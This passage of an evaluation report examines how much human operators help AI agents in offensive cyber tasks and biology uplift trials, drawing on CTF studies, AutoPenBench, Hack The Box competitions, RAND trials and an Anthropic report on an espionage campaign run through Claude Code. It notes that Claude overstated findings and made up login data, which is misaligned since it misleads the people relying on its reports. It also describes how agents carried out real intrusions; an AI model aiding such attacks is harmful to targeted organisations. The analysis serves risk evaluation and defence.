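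An agent's success rate with hints from someone who knows the answer isn't an upper limit on what it could achieve with an operator's help. The agent gets the hints before the run starts, so they can't respond to a mistake it makes two hours later. An operator who watches the run could notice that mistake and help correct it, even if they know less about the target.

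## When a person intervenes during the run

Few published experiments let a person watch an agent's attack and step in when it goes wrong. The closest is a small trial in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, the February 2026 study by researchers at IBM and William & Mary that also compared four scaffolds on 17 CTFs.

The strongest agent in that comparison was a proprietary security assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Working alone, it scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams in the live competition. The researchers then asked the assistant's developers to help it with the five challenges it had failed. The developers' software shows the agent's work live and lets a person send a short hint, install a missing tool or do a step for the agent. The researchers call this pair hacking. With help, the agent solved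 two more challenges, which raised its score to 5,700 points and moved it into first place.

Human help raised the agent's score by 800 points. Easy challenges were worth 300 points, medium ones 500 and hard ones 1,000, so the agent solved one more easy challenge and one more medium one with help. Alone, it had failed one easy challenge, three medium ones and one hard one. Two medium challenges and the hard one therefore remained unsolved.

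All five challenges were harder than their labels suggest. None of the 12 combinations of scaffold and model had solved any of them. Three had no solves by human teams, and only about 2% of teams solved each of the other two. Agents had failed up to 36 times at each challenge, so the two successes are unlikely to be luck.

### Three light interventions

The study describes one of the two rescues in detail. The agent had to recover a password from a program that opens in a graphical window, but its machine had no display, so the program wouldn't start. The agent spent its whole budget trying to make it run. In the pair-hacking attempt, a person with experience of reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original source code) stepped in three times:

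1. They ended the futile attempts to run the program and had the agent study its code instead.
2. They supplied a file that the agent needed but couldn't download because a firewall blocked it.
3. They confirmed that the agent had correctly understood one part of the program, then prompted it to look more widely through the code. The agent found the piece it had missed and worked out the answer.

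These interventions required different amounts of skill. Almost anyone could notice that the agent was stuck on the same problem, though suggesting a different approach takes some knowledge of the field. Supplying the file required little more than access to it. But before prompting the wider search, the helper had to check the agent's reading of the code, which an amateur probably couldn't have done. Nobody tested whether the agent would have succeeded with only the two easier interventions.

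Evaluators could also have prevented some of the trouble by giving the machine a display and letting the file through the firewall. Under METR's guidelines, those restrictions would count as bugs if the evaluators hadn't intended them. So this rescue was partly a repair to the test setup and partly expert advice about one program.

The trial is far too small to give a rescue rate. Two successes in five give a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 85%. The helpers had built the agent, so they knew its behavior better than most operators would. It is also unclear whether they had seen the solutions. The study reports no time or cost for the two rescues or for the three attempts that failed even with help.

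The researchers also did not give the agent another attempt alone for comparison. With the missing display, a retry would have met the same obstacle, so the help probably made the difference. There is no similar reason to credit the help in the other rescue. A better test would save the state of the failed run just before the intervention, then continue from it several times with the help and several times without.

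### When the person is the bottleneck

The same study gives a much less favourable picture of people working with AI. Of the 95 contestants in the 24-hour competition, 41 took part in the research and could use a chat assistant with the same three Claude models that the agents used. Most were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered a CTF before. The researchers analysed 2,299 messages from 38 of them.

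Before the competition, most participants expected to work through problems with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge and ask for a solution. When the assistant suggested a command, players typically ran it and pasted back the result, with a median gap of 23 seconds. They rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands after reviewing them. The challenge author read a sample of the chats and thought some players were just acting as an interface between the model and the computer. A person who only relays commands and results can't rescue a run, because they add no information or judgement.

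Agents didn't need anyone to relay messages. Three of the 12 combinations scored well enough to finish second, third and fifth among the human teams. The best one cost about $95 in model time for all 17 challenges.

This result does not contradict the pair-hacking trial, because the two made different comparisons. In the competition, the players had a chat assistant and did much of the work on the computer themselves, while the agents could run commands, install tools and continue for many steps without waiting for anyone. In pair hacking, the agent kept all these advantages and a person spoke up only occasionally. The competition therefore shows that an agent can outperform people using a chat assistant, but it does not show that adding a person to an agent makes the agent worse.

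When using the assistant, players who reported more experience with AI succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was known, compared with 27% for players who reported less. The gap may partly reflect knowledge of security, since the highest scorers tended to report expertise in both AI and security.

Some of the weakest players kept submitting the same challenge in the same conversation, hoping for a better answer. The study reports that this worked only 13% of the time, although its appendix appears to define that figure as a failure rate. Either way, the pass@k formula for independent attempts doesn't apply to these retries, because the failed answers stayed in the conversation and could influence the next one.

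Stronger players contributed ideas about how a challenge worked, along with error messages and other details that the model couldn't see. On a difficult hardware challenge, one team asked pointed questions in its chats and solved the entire first part, getting much further than the agents. On an easier programming challenge, the same team supplied only the original text and did no better than the agents. One team's results on two challenges illustrate the effect of good guidance but are too few to measure it.

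A beginner could learn to help to a limited extent. One player with no experience in any CTF subject kept asking the assistant to explain things, used the answers to set it new tasks, and finished second among such players. The player said afterwards that their greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask. An operator trying to rescue an agent on an unfamiliar target would have the same problem.

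### What the person did in AutoPenBench

Gioacchini and colleagues compared an unaided agent with an assisted one on far more tasks. Their benchmark, AutoPenBench, has 22 simple exercises, like those in an introductory security course, and 11 systems with real, publicly known weaknesses. The table shows how many tasks each agent solved.

| Type of task | Tasks | Agent alone | Agent with help |
|---|---|---|---|
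| Network security | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Access control | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Web security | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Cryptography | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| All simple exercises | 22 | 6 (27%) | 13 (59%) |
| Real-world weaknesses | 11 | 1 (9%) | 8 (73%) |
| Total | 33 | 7 (21%) | 21 (64%) |

The human helper planned the work by dividing the goal into smaller tasks, and gave them to the agent one at a time. The agent worked on each task alone until it judged that it had finished or reached a limit. It then wrote a report, which the person read before choosing the next instruction. The agent ran all the commands itself.

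An earlier version of the paper gives an example with eight instructions. Six only name the next stage, such as finding the target or submitting the flag. Another tells the agent to keep looking, and one tells it to correct a mistake it has made. Only the last two look like responses to a run that was going badly. The agent would have received most of the instructions even if everything had gone well, so the 14 additional successes don't show how many failing runs the operator rescued.

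The assisted agent also kept less in memory, because after each small task the software erased the detailed record of what the agent had done and kept only its report. Gioacchini and colleagues credit part of the improvement to this clean-up, which removed distracting text, and part to the smaller tasks, which helped the agent stay focused. They didn't test either change separately from the person's guidance, so we can't tell how much of the gap between 21% and 64% came from dividing up the work.

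Finding out whether software could replace the operator would require testing at least two more agents. One would get the same memory clean-up but plan its own work. The other would follow a fixed list of small tasks, and nobody would read its reports. If either did nearly as well as the assisted agent, an attacker could get most of the benefit without an operator during each run.

The person's knowledge probably mattered too. Gioacchini and colleagues state that their results assume a helper who already knows the weaknesses, and they leave other kinds of helper to future work. A helper with that knowledge can reveal part of the answer just by choosing the next task.

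The results fit the explanation that the helper mainly pointed the agent in the right direction. For the tests on real-world weaknesses, the researchers chose ones for which a standard security toolkit already contained a working attack, so a large part of the task was recognising which attack applied. The unaided agent found the weakness in only about half of the 11 systems. With help, it found all 11 and exploited nine, though in one of them it ran out of steps before submitting the flag. In the cryptography exercises, the unaided agent had already identified the weaknesses but couldn't finish the attacks, and help produced only one more success. But dividing up the work may also help more on longer tasks, so these results don't settle the question.

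That one cryptography success took very little help. The unaided agent had recovered the secret key but left off the last two characters of the flag, while the assisted agent submitted the whole flag. Even a repair this small requires somebody to realise that the answer is incomplete.

Retrying might have closed some of the gap between the unaided and assisted agents. Gioacchini and colleagues ran the unaided agent ten more times on one access-control task that it had failed in the main comparison, and it succeeded at least once. The assisted agent's success on that task therefore doesn't prove that help was necessary. A fair comparison would give the unaided agent enough extra attempts to match the time the helper spent, but the paper doesn't report that time.

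These results are now mainly of historical interest, because they come from an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and models from 2026 have completed whole cyber ranges without human help. A success rate can triple only if the agent fails most of the time, so multiplying a current model's score by three is not a valid way to allow for human help.

### PentestGPT and unrecorded help

A score is hard to interpret when nobody records what the person did, as experiments with an earlier system, PentestGPT, show. PentestGPT suggests what to do next, and a person carries out the suggestions and reports the results. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that PentestGPT completed 4 of 10 selected machines on Hack The Box, a training platform for security professionals. The model fees came to $131.50, or about $33 per completed machine, not counting the person's labour.

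*Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) questions how much of this success belonged to the model, because PentestGPT's developer did some of the steps independently in a published demonstration. When the paper's researchers tested models using PentestGPT with only a little human help, the models did not complete penetration tests (authorised attacks that check a system's security) from start to finish.

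The two results are compatible if the person contributed more in the earlier test. An expert who takes over whenever the model gets stuck can complete many machines with a fairly weak model, while someone allowed only to pass on results may complete very few with the same model. "Human assistance" can describe either arrangement, so a score for an assisted agent is hard to interpret without a record of who did each step.

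The later paper's finding also shows that help doesn't always lead to a rescue. An agent may need so many corrections that the operator ends up doing the attack. The agent might then contribute a faster search or some useful code, but the operator's skill determines whether the attack succeeds.

### Teams with agents and teams without

Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* (March 2026) reports a much larger comparison from a 72-hour competition in November 2025. It covers 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision and 958 all-human teams. All the teams faced the same 36 challenges, and the figures include only teams that attempted at least one.

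About 73% of the teams with agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the teams without. Teams with agents had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as teams without. Among the top 5% of each group, that ratio fell to 1.69, although the teams with agents were about four times as fast.

Hack The Box calculated the 3.2 figure by dividing the solve rate of teams with agents by that of the other teams for each challenge, then averaging the ratios. One large ratio can raise this average a lot. Suppose both groups solve one challenge 50% of the time, and teams with agents solve another 10% of the time, compared with 1% for the others. The ratios are 1 and 10, which average 5.5, but the average solve rates are 30% with agents and 25.5% without. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box gives average solve rates of 27% with agents and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7.

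These figures compare teams that used agents with teams that didn't. They don't show how often a person had to save an agent from failure, because there was no group of agents working without people. The teams also chose their own tools, so those with agents may have differed from the others in skill or motivation. Hack The Box sells security training and has a commercial interest in the conclusion that companies should train their staff to work with AI.

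Descriptions of the competition differ on how much people were involved. Hack The Box says humans supervised the agents. The CTF study, whose proprietary assistant was among the top performers, calls the competition "AI-only". Some teams may have guided their agents closely while others left them alone, and the published averages don't distinguish between them.

The best team without agents solved all 36 challenges, and the best team with agents solved 32. There were three challenges that no team with agents solved. On those three at least, having a person in charge wasn't enough to get an agent to the answer, even though a team without agents found it. The supervisors may have lacked the necessary skill, or may not have tried to intervene.

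*The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* (Hack The Box, August 2026) reports figures from a later competition for corporate security teams. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had at least one account registered to an AI agent. Agents made up 2.7% of accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags. Hack The Box acknowledges that this doesn't prove the agents caused the teams' success. Pogorelec (2026) observes in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that the teams that brought agents were those that least needed help. If attackers behave in the same way, the people supervising agents will often be skilled, and evaluations with novice operators will understate what these supervisors can do.

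### Four to six decisions in a real campaign

Real attackers have also worked alongside agents. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic detected the activity in September 2025 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it.

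Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic adds that people had to intervene at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. People chose the targets, decided when to move from gathering information to attacking, approved the use of stolen login details, and decided which data to take.

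The full report gives approximate times for two sequences of work. In one, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, the agent worked for two to six hours and the operator for 5 to 20 minutes. If the operator's shorter times go with the agent's shorter times, the operator spent about 3% to 6% as long as the agent. Figures for an operator's time in a real attack are rare, but these cover only reviewing findings and giving approval, not repairing a failed run.

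The number of decision points doesn't measure the number of rescues either. Suppose an operator approves four stages of an attack and the agent completes each without trouble. The campaign has four decision points but no rescues, because the agent could have finished with a single approval at the start. If the agent instead gets stuck six times between approvals and the operator gets it moving again each time, the campaign still has four decision points but now has six rescues.

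Attackers also have reasons to keep control of an agent that needs no help. A careless action may alert the target, and an espionage group may care which data it takes. Approvals of this kind show how much the operators trusted the agent or how much risk they would accept, but are weak evidence of what it could have done alone.

A per-campaign figure can also understate how many decisions each success took, because some campaigns fail. Suppose each of the 30 targets counted as one campaign, each campaign needed five decisions, and five intrusions succeeded. The operators would have made 150 decisions, or 30 for every success. The real total may be lower, since unsuccessful campaigns may have ended early, but Anthropic doesn't give it. Counting decisions during a campaign also leaves out the operators' work building the software that coordinated the agents.

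### Checking successes that weren't real

The operators also had to verify the agent's results before relying on them. According to Anthropic, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. It claimed to have login details that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery.

A grading program does this checking in an evaluation, but a real operator has to do it or find software that can. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, a commentary on the case, concludes that this checking slowed the campaign and remained a practical barrier to attacks run without people.

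False claims therefore add to the work of supervising an agent even when its run ends well. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular reports how long the operators spent checking, and it isn't clear how much of that time is included in the short review times in the two examples.

### What changed by September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The approach it had seen in one state-sponsored campaign had spread to criminals, political activists and individuals. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the work. People still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

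Human operators played different roles in two espionage operations. In one, which Anthropic links to Russia, the operator stepped in mainly to refine the instructions that controlled the automated work, which is closer to improving a scaffold than to rescuing a single run. In the other, Chinese-speaking operators left research running unattended but took a more active part in the intrusions.

In a set of financially motivated attacks, the operators gave the AI a general goal and let it examine the target, write programs and keep trying until the task was complete. Anthropic says these operators may often not have understood the systems they were attacking. If so, they couldn't have supplied the kind of knowledge that the helper had in AutoPenBench. They could still order a retry, choose another target or tell the agent which result they wanted.

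These attackers could also move on to easier targets instead of rescuing an agent that got stuck, so their successes are poor evidence of how much effort it would take to rescue a failed attack on one particular organisation.

The two reports suggest that more kinds of attackers now delegate most of the work, but they don't establish a trend towards less human involvement. Anthropic selected the 2026 cases because they were notable or new, and says that they aren't typical misuse. Its descriptions of what people did in each case can't be converted into a number comparable with the earlier figure of four to six decisions. The hacking cases also involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so they don't show how much help an attacker would need when using its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

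### What one company can see

Anthropic can observe what people do with Claude, but not everything else they do. It based its estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the work on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. The day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic corrected the claim that requests had peaked at thousands per second. There were thousands in total, often several per second. Anthropic did not change its estimate of AI's share.

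Because of the missing information, that estimate could be too high or too low. If an operator tested a password by hand, fixed a program on their own computer or asked a colleague for advice, Anthropic would not see it, and the true human share would be higher than it appears. If the attackers also used another company's model, the share done by AI might be higher, but Claude's part would be smaller. Irregular similarly notes that when attackers divide a campaign among several providers, each provider sees only a fragment of it.

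A rescue can be especially hard for the provider to see. Suppose an agent gets stuck because it lacks a file. The operator finds the file, puts it on the agent's machine and tells the agent to continue. The provider's records might show only a failed step, a pause and a short message, so the provider couldn't tell whether the operator spent two minutes or two days finding the file.

The company also sees only the misuse it detects. Campaigns that needed many corrections may have produced more messages for its monitoring to catch, or they may have failed before anyone noticed. Without knowing which is more common, nobody can use the detected cases to estimate how often operators in general have to rescue their agents.

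## What human-uplift studies add

A provider's records can't show what an attacker would have managed without the model. Researchers can test this by giving the same task to some people with a model and to others without it. The difference between the groups' results is called uplift, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify a study's design, what the study estimates or the direction of the effect.

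### How an uplift study works

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153-person laboratory trial that CSIS cites. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Researchers need to state participants' skill level because the same model might help a beginner a lot and an expert not at all.

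A computer program randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, such as patience. Teams in Hack The Box's competition data were not randomly assigned to use agents, so the agents may not have caused the weaker results that IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports for less-skilled teams with agents.

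The comparison group had search engines, textbooks and videos, because an attacker without AI would have them too. Comparing the model's users with people who had none of these would overstate the model's effect by counting help the users could have found without it.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks. The researchers registered the trial before it began, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

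### Why uplift and rescue can differ

Measuring how much an operator rescues requires a different comparison, between the agent with the operator and the agent alone. The figures below are invented and show the chance of completing an attack.

| Who is working | Person alone | Agent alone | Together | Uplift | Gain from the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, strong agent | 2% | 70% | 72% | 70 points | 2 points |
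| Expert, weak agent | 60% | 5% | 65% | 5 points | 60 points |
| Expert, average agent | 20% | 20% | 60% | 40 points | 40 points |

The novice becomes far more dangerous but rescues few attempts, because the agent would usually have succeeded anyway. The expert raises the weak agent's score from 5% to 65%, but mostly by doing the attack, so this isn't a rescue that takes little effort. The last row is the only one where the person and the agent together achieve something that neither does well alone.

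A trial that tests people with and without the model would find large uplift in both the first row and the last, and couldn't tell them apart. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, therefore recommend three groups: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. If H, AI and HAI are the three groups' results, they define an uplift ratio and a synergy ratio:

U = HAI / H

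S = HAI / max(H, AI)

The novice's uplift ratio is 36, but the synergy ratio (S) is only 1.03. When the agent alone does better than the person alone, S is the factor by which the person improves the agent's result. When the person alone does better, as in the second row, neither ratio measures that improvement, and a reader has to divide HAI by AI, which gives 13.

### Chatbots in 2025 and agents in 2026

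The main cybersecurity trial found little uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people whom the research institute RAND tested for UK AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. They had eight hours to attempt three end-to-end attack chains.

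Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. The estimates for completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, and even an 18-point gap can easily fall short of significance. In a hypothetical trial with 40 people per group, for example, completion rates of 39% and 21% would give a 95% interval of about −2 to 38 points, which includes zero.

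Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, because the models helped people get started and perhaps kept them motivated, rather than improving every step equally. Among people who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but these differences weren't significant either. Comparing only the people who finished also loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because AI may have helped slower people finish who otherwise wouldn't have.

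RAND got a very different result when it then gave the same challenges to newer models running in Claude Code. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents using Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total model fees. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only to deal with frozen processes.

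Freeing a frozen process is about as easy as a rescue gets. An attentive amateur can notice that nothing is happening, and METR would call the failure spurious. How much this help contributed to the result depends on how many runs froze and whether the agents would have recovered by themselves.

The two RAND studies together show why a small uplift estimate is poor evidence that a model's ability is harmless. In the first, people had to carry out a chatbot's advice themselves, like the contestants in the 24-hour CTF competition, while in the second an agent did the work. The second study also used newer models, so the switch from chatbot to agent may explain only part of the improvement. At least one agent also built on progress a different model had made on the same target, which saved time and money.

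Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people with no security expertise could now solve these challenges if they can install Claude Code. That is likely, given how simple the prompts were, but RAND didn't randomly assign novices to use the agent. Such a trial would probably show very large uplift on the harder chains, where people had almost always failed, and very few cases of a novice rescuing the agent's failed attempts.

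### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the biology trial, 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models had no effect.

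Other measures slightly favoured the people who had models. On one core task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, and they succeeded about six days earlier. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was larger, and significant, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, but having a model may have affected who kept attending. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

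The researchers also pooled the results using a statistical model they chose after seeing the data, and estimated that AI would multiply success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit fits the evidence best, and a very large one is unlikely for these AI models and users.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an earlier pilot, a 2024 laboratory experiment with eight people, which found no sign of uplift. Everyone, including those without a model, did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, so there was little room for improvement. A trial can miss uplift when its tasks are too easy as well as when they are too hard.

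### Biology on a screen

Uplift looks much larger when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87.

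That figure is an odds ratio, so reading it as a ratio of success rates exaggerates the difference. The adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The sample is also smaller than the amount of data suggests. Ten people without a science background answered the questions in six of the eight sets, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who could program, typically did one longer task each.

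The size of the uplift also depended on which sources the comparison group had. When the researchers gave every participant the published paper behind one long task, models gave no advantage. People without models averaged 58.2% and people with them 53.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Similarly, hints narrowed the gap between models in AgentCyberRange.

Planning exercises also show substantial uplift. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25% (±13 points), those who also had the weaker Sonnet 4 averaged 42% (±11), and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards averaged 63% (±13).

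Anthropic reported an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Ratios like these are unstable when the groups are small. If both scores behind the Opus 4 ratio were off by their full margins in opposite directions, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3, though that is unlikely. Every participant's plan also contained at least one critical failure, so even a much higher score didn't mean the plan was workable.

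### What the person added

Most uplift trials don't test the model working alone, but two of the biology studies did. In both, people often added little or nothing to what the model could do.

Zhang and colleagues found that models alone usually outscored novices who were using models. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model scored 60.5% and assisted novices scored 42.2%. On another set, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%. Although the models greatly improved the novices' scores, the novices' involvement made the models' results worse.

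The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The novices may have contributed something useful, but they could search the web and consult several models, while each model on its own answered from a single prompt. Some participants also found the exam questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that set early.

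Anthropic made a similar comparison for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Biologists with doctoral-level training had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol, and graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic also had the model write five protocols as an agent.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
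| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six others who had only the internet, but slightly worse than the agent. There were too few protocols for the difference from the agent to be meaningful. Still, the result gives no sign that even trained biologists could fix the model's remaining mistakes, though they were using it as an assistant rather than fixing an agent's failed runs.

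The table also shows how noisy such small trials are. People with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than people with the older Opus 4.5, but the newer model may not have been worse. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the other groups had only three days.

### Whether people noticed the model's mistakes

An operator can't correct an error without noticing it, and novices in these trials seem to have missed many. In the laboratory trial, the models often recommended the wrong materials for one task. Participants with models first requested materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

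Hong and colleagues also found that the amount of text participants exchanged with the models didn't predict success on the task where they tested this. They suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question. Experts can do both, which may be why AI looks more useful in studies of trained researchers.

In the computer-based study, about 83% of the novices tried to verify the models' answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing different models. But those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This is only a correlation, though it fits the finding that models alone often did better. A novice who overrules a model that knows more will often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

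Participants' confidence was a poor guide to what needed checking. When they said they were 100% sure, those with models scored about 45% on average and those without scored about 35%. Having a model therefore improved their judgement somewhat but left them badly overconfident.

Even experts struggle outside their own field. Several of the specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic found it most helpful in the areas they knew least about. One warned that this might be partly because errors there are hard to spot. In a separate planning trial, graders found that the model had sometimes developed a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it, so the person's mistake also went uncorrected.

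An operator gets more feedback from hacking than from these written tasks, since a failed login is obvious at once. Novices' failure to catch errors in biology therefore doesn't show that they would do as badly with a hacking agent, at least when the target's response shows the mistake.

### From strong benchmark scores to weak results

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their high scores on biology benchmarks, but those scores didn't lead to completed laboratory work. Some of the knowledge was hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching.

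In the computer-based study, people using the models did benefit from part of the models' ability. Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets with expert results. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices.

RAND's results with agents suggest that much more of a model's ability can carry over to a novice's results when nobody has to relay the work. For cyberattacks, an agent's unaided score may therefore be a better guide than an old chatbot trial to what a novice could achieve. In laboratory work, a person still has to do the physical steps, so a benchmark of written questions can easily make the model look more useful than it is.

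### How far the trials resemble an attack

Human trials are slow compared with the pace of new models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. RAND published its cyber trial in May 2026, four months after it ended. By then, agents that could solve all of its challenges were on sale. The results remain useful evidence about how people work with a given kind of tool, but they quickly become outdated as estimates of current risk.

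The older trials are now mainly of historical interest. In two studies published in 2024, RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, and OpenAI tested 100 people on related research tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues list uplift ratios of 0.94 and 1.15 for these studies, neither statistically significant. Meta tested 62 of its own staff on a cybersecurity challenge and found no significant effect either.

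Participants also differ from determined attackers, who may spend months on one goal, recruit help or practise with a model. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that a truly representative group of participants is probably impossible. It recommends recording participants' individual characteristics and studying how they interact with AI to learn why uplift happens.

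*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that bonuses may greatly affect participants' performance and give them a reason to break the rules. People in the comparison group might use a commercial chatbot at home, or participants who know each other might share answers, and either would make the uplift look too small. Zhang and colleagues relied partly on hourly pay without bonuses to discourage cheating, but this may also have weakened the incentive to persist. In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to occasionally using AI, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

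Safe stand-in tasks can make a real attack look easier or harder than it is. Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying a working laboratory, simplifying some tasks and not requiring participants to join the steps into one project. But they also prohibited outside help and study between sessions, which a real attacker could use. Anthropic calls its written planning trials imperfect proxies because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

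### The case for measuring harmful uplift directly

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that developers should make these trials a standard part of safety testing. Benchmarks test a model without a user. Human reviewers judge whether its answers look harmful but don't try to use them. In red teaming, testers try to provoke dangerous output and usually stop when they get it. None of these methods measures how much more harm a person could do with the model than with a search engine and ordinary software.

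Human-uplift trials are rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and listed a trial only for Anthropic. Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate nine public evaluations of harmful tasks. Many had small samples or missing details, and only OpenAI's had public data.

They want researchers who run safety trials to worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm. Researchers should choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold increase, and recruit enough people to have a 95% chance of detecting it. Before calling a model safe, researchers should show that any effect is smaller than a limit set in advance, which is a stronger claim than finding no significant difference.

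By that standard, the laboratory trial is informative despite its small size. It could not reliably detect a doubling, but the upper end of its interval is 2.62, so it is strong evidence against a fivefold increase in completing the core tasks. This applies only to novices using mid-2025 models under the trial's conditions.

Cost is a serious objection to human-uplift trials, especially when success is rare. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 28 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 50%. For a rise from 1% to 5%, also a fivefold increase, it would need about 470 per group. Almost nobody completes the most dangerous tasks in many cases, so those tasks would often need the largest trials.

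The uplift ratio is also hard to interpret at low success rates. An increase from 10% to 50% and an increase from 1% to 5% both give U = 5, although the first adds 40 percentage points and the second only 4. If nobody in the comparison group succeeds and somebody with the model does, the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a warning that the model has given people a new ability, but if the comparison group is small, everyone in it could have failed by chance.

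To keep up with new models, they propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a benchmark score, and each β is the weight that earlier trials suggest for that score. Developers would run a new human trial as an occasional check, or when the prediction passed a set limit. This would be much cheaper, but it assumes that benchmark scores have a stable relationship with what people achieve. A formula fitted to people using chatbots in 2025 could easily have missed the change when agents began doing the work themselves.

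Choosing safe tasks raises a similar difficulty. Vaccaro and colleagues would rate tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then test whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on a similar one. But someone eventually has to check the prediction on the dangerous task, which researchers were trying to avoid. Testing a series of increasingly realistic but still harmless tasks would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

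Despite these difficulties, researchers could learn more from the trials they do run. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* already calls for observers to watch participants directly. If the observers also timed each correction participants made to the model's work, and the trial included the model working alone, the same experiment could measure both uplift and the human effort each rescue took.

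## Turning a failed score into a judgement of risk

Someone has to decide whether a model that failed its tests is safe enough to release. The tests leave out a lot, including most of what a capable operator could do, so a cautious developer sets the score that triggers action below the score it considers dangerous. The gap between the two is a safety margin.

### What a safety margin has to cover

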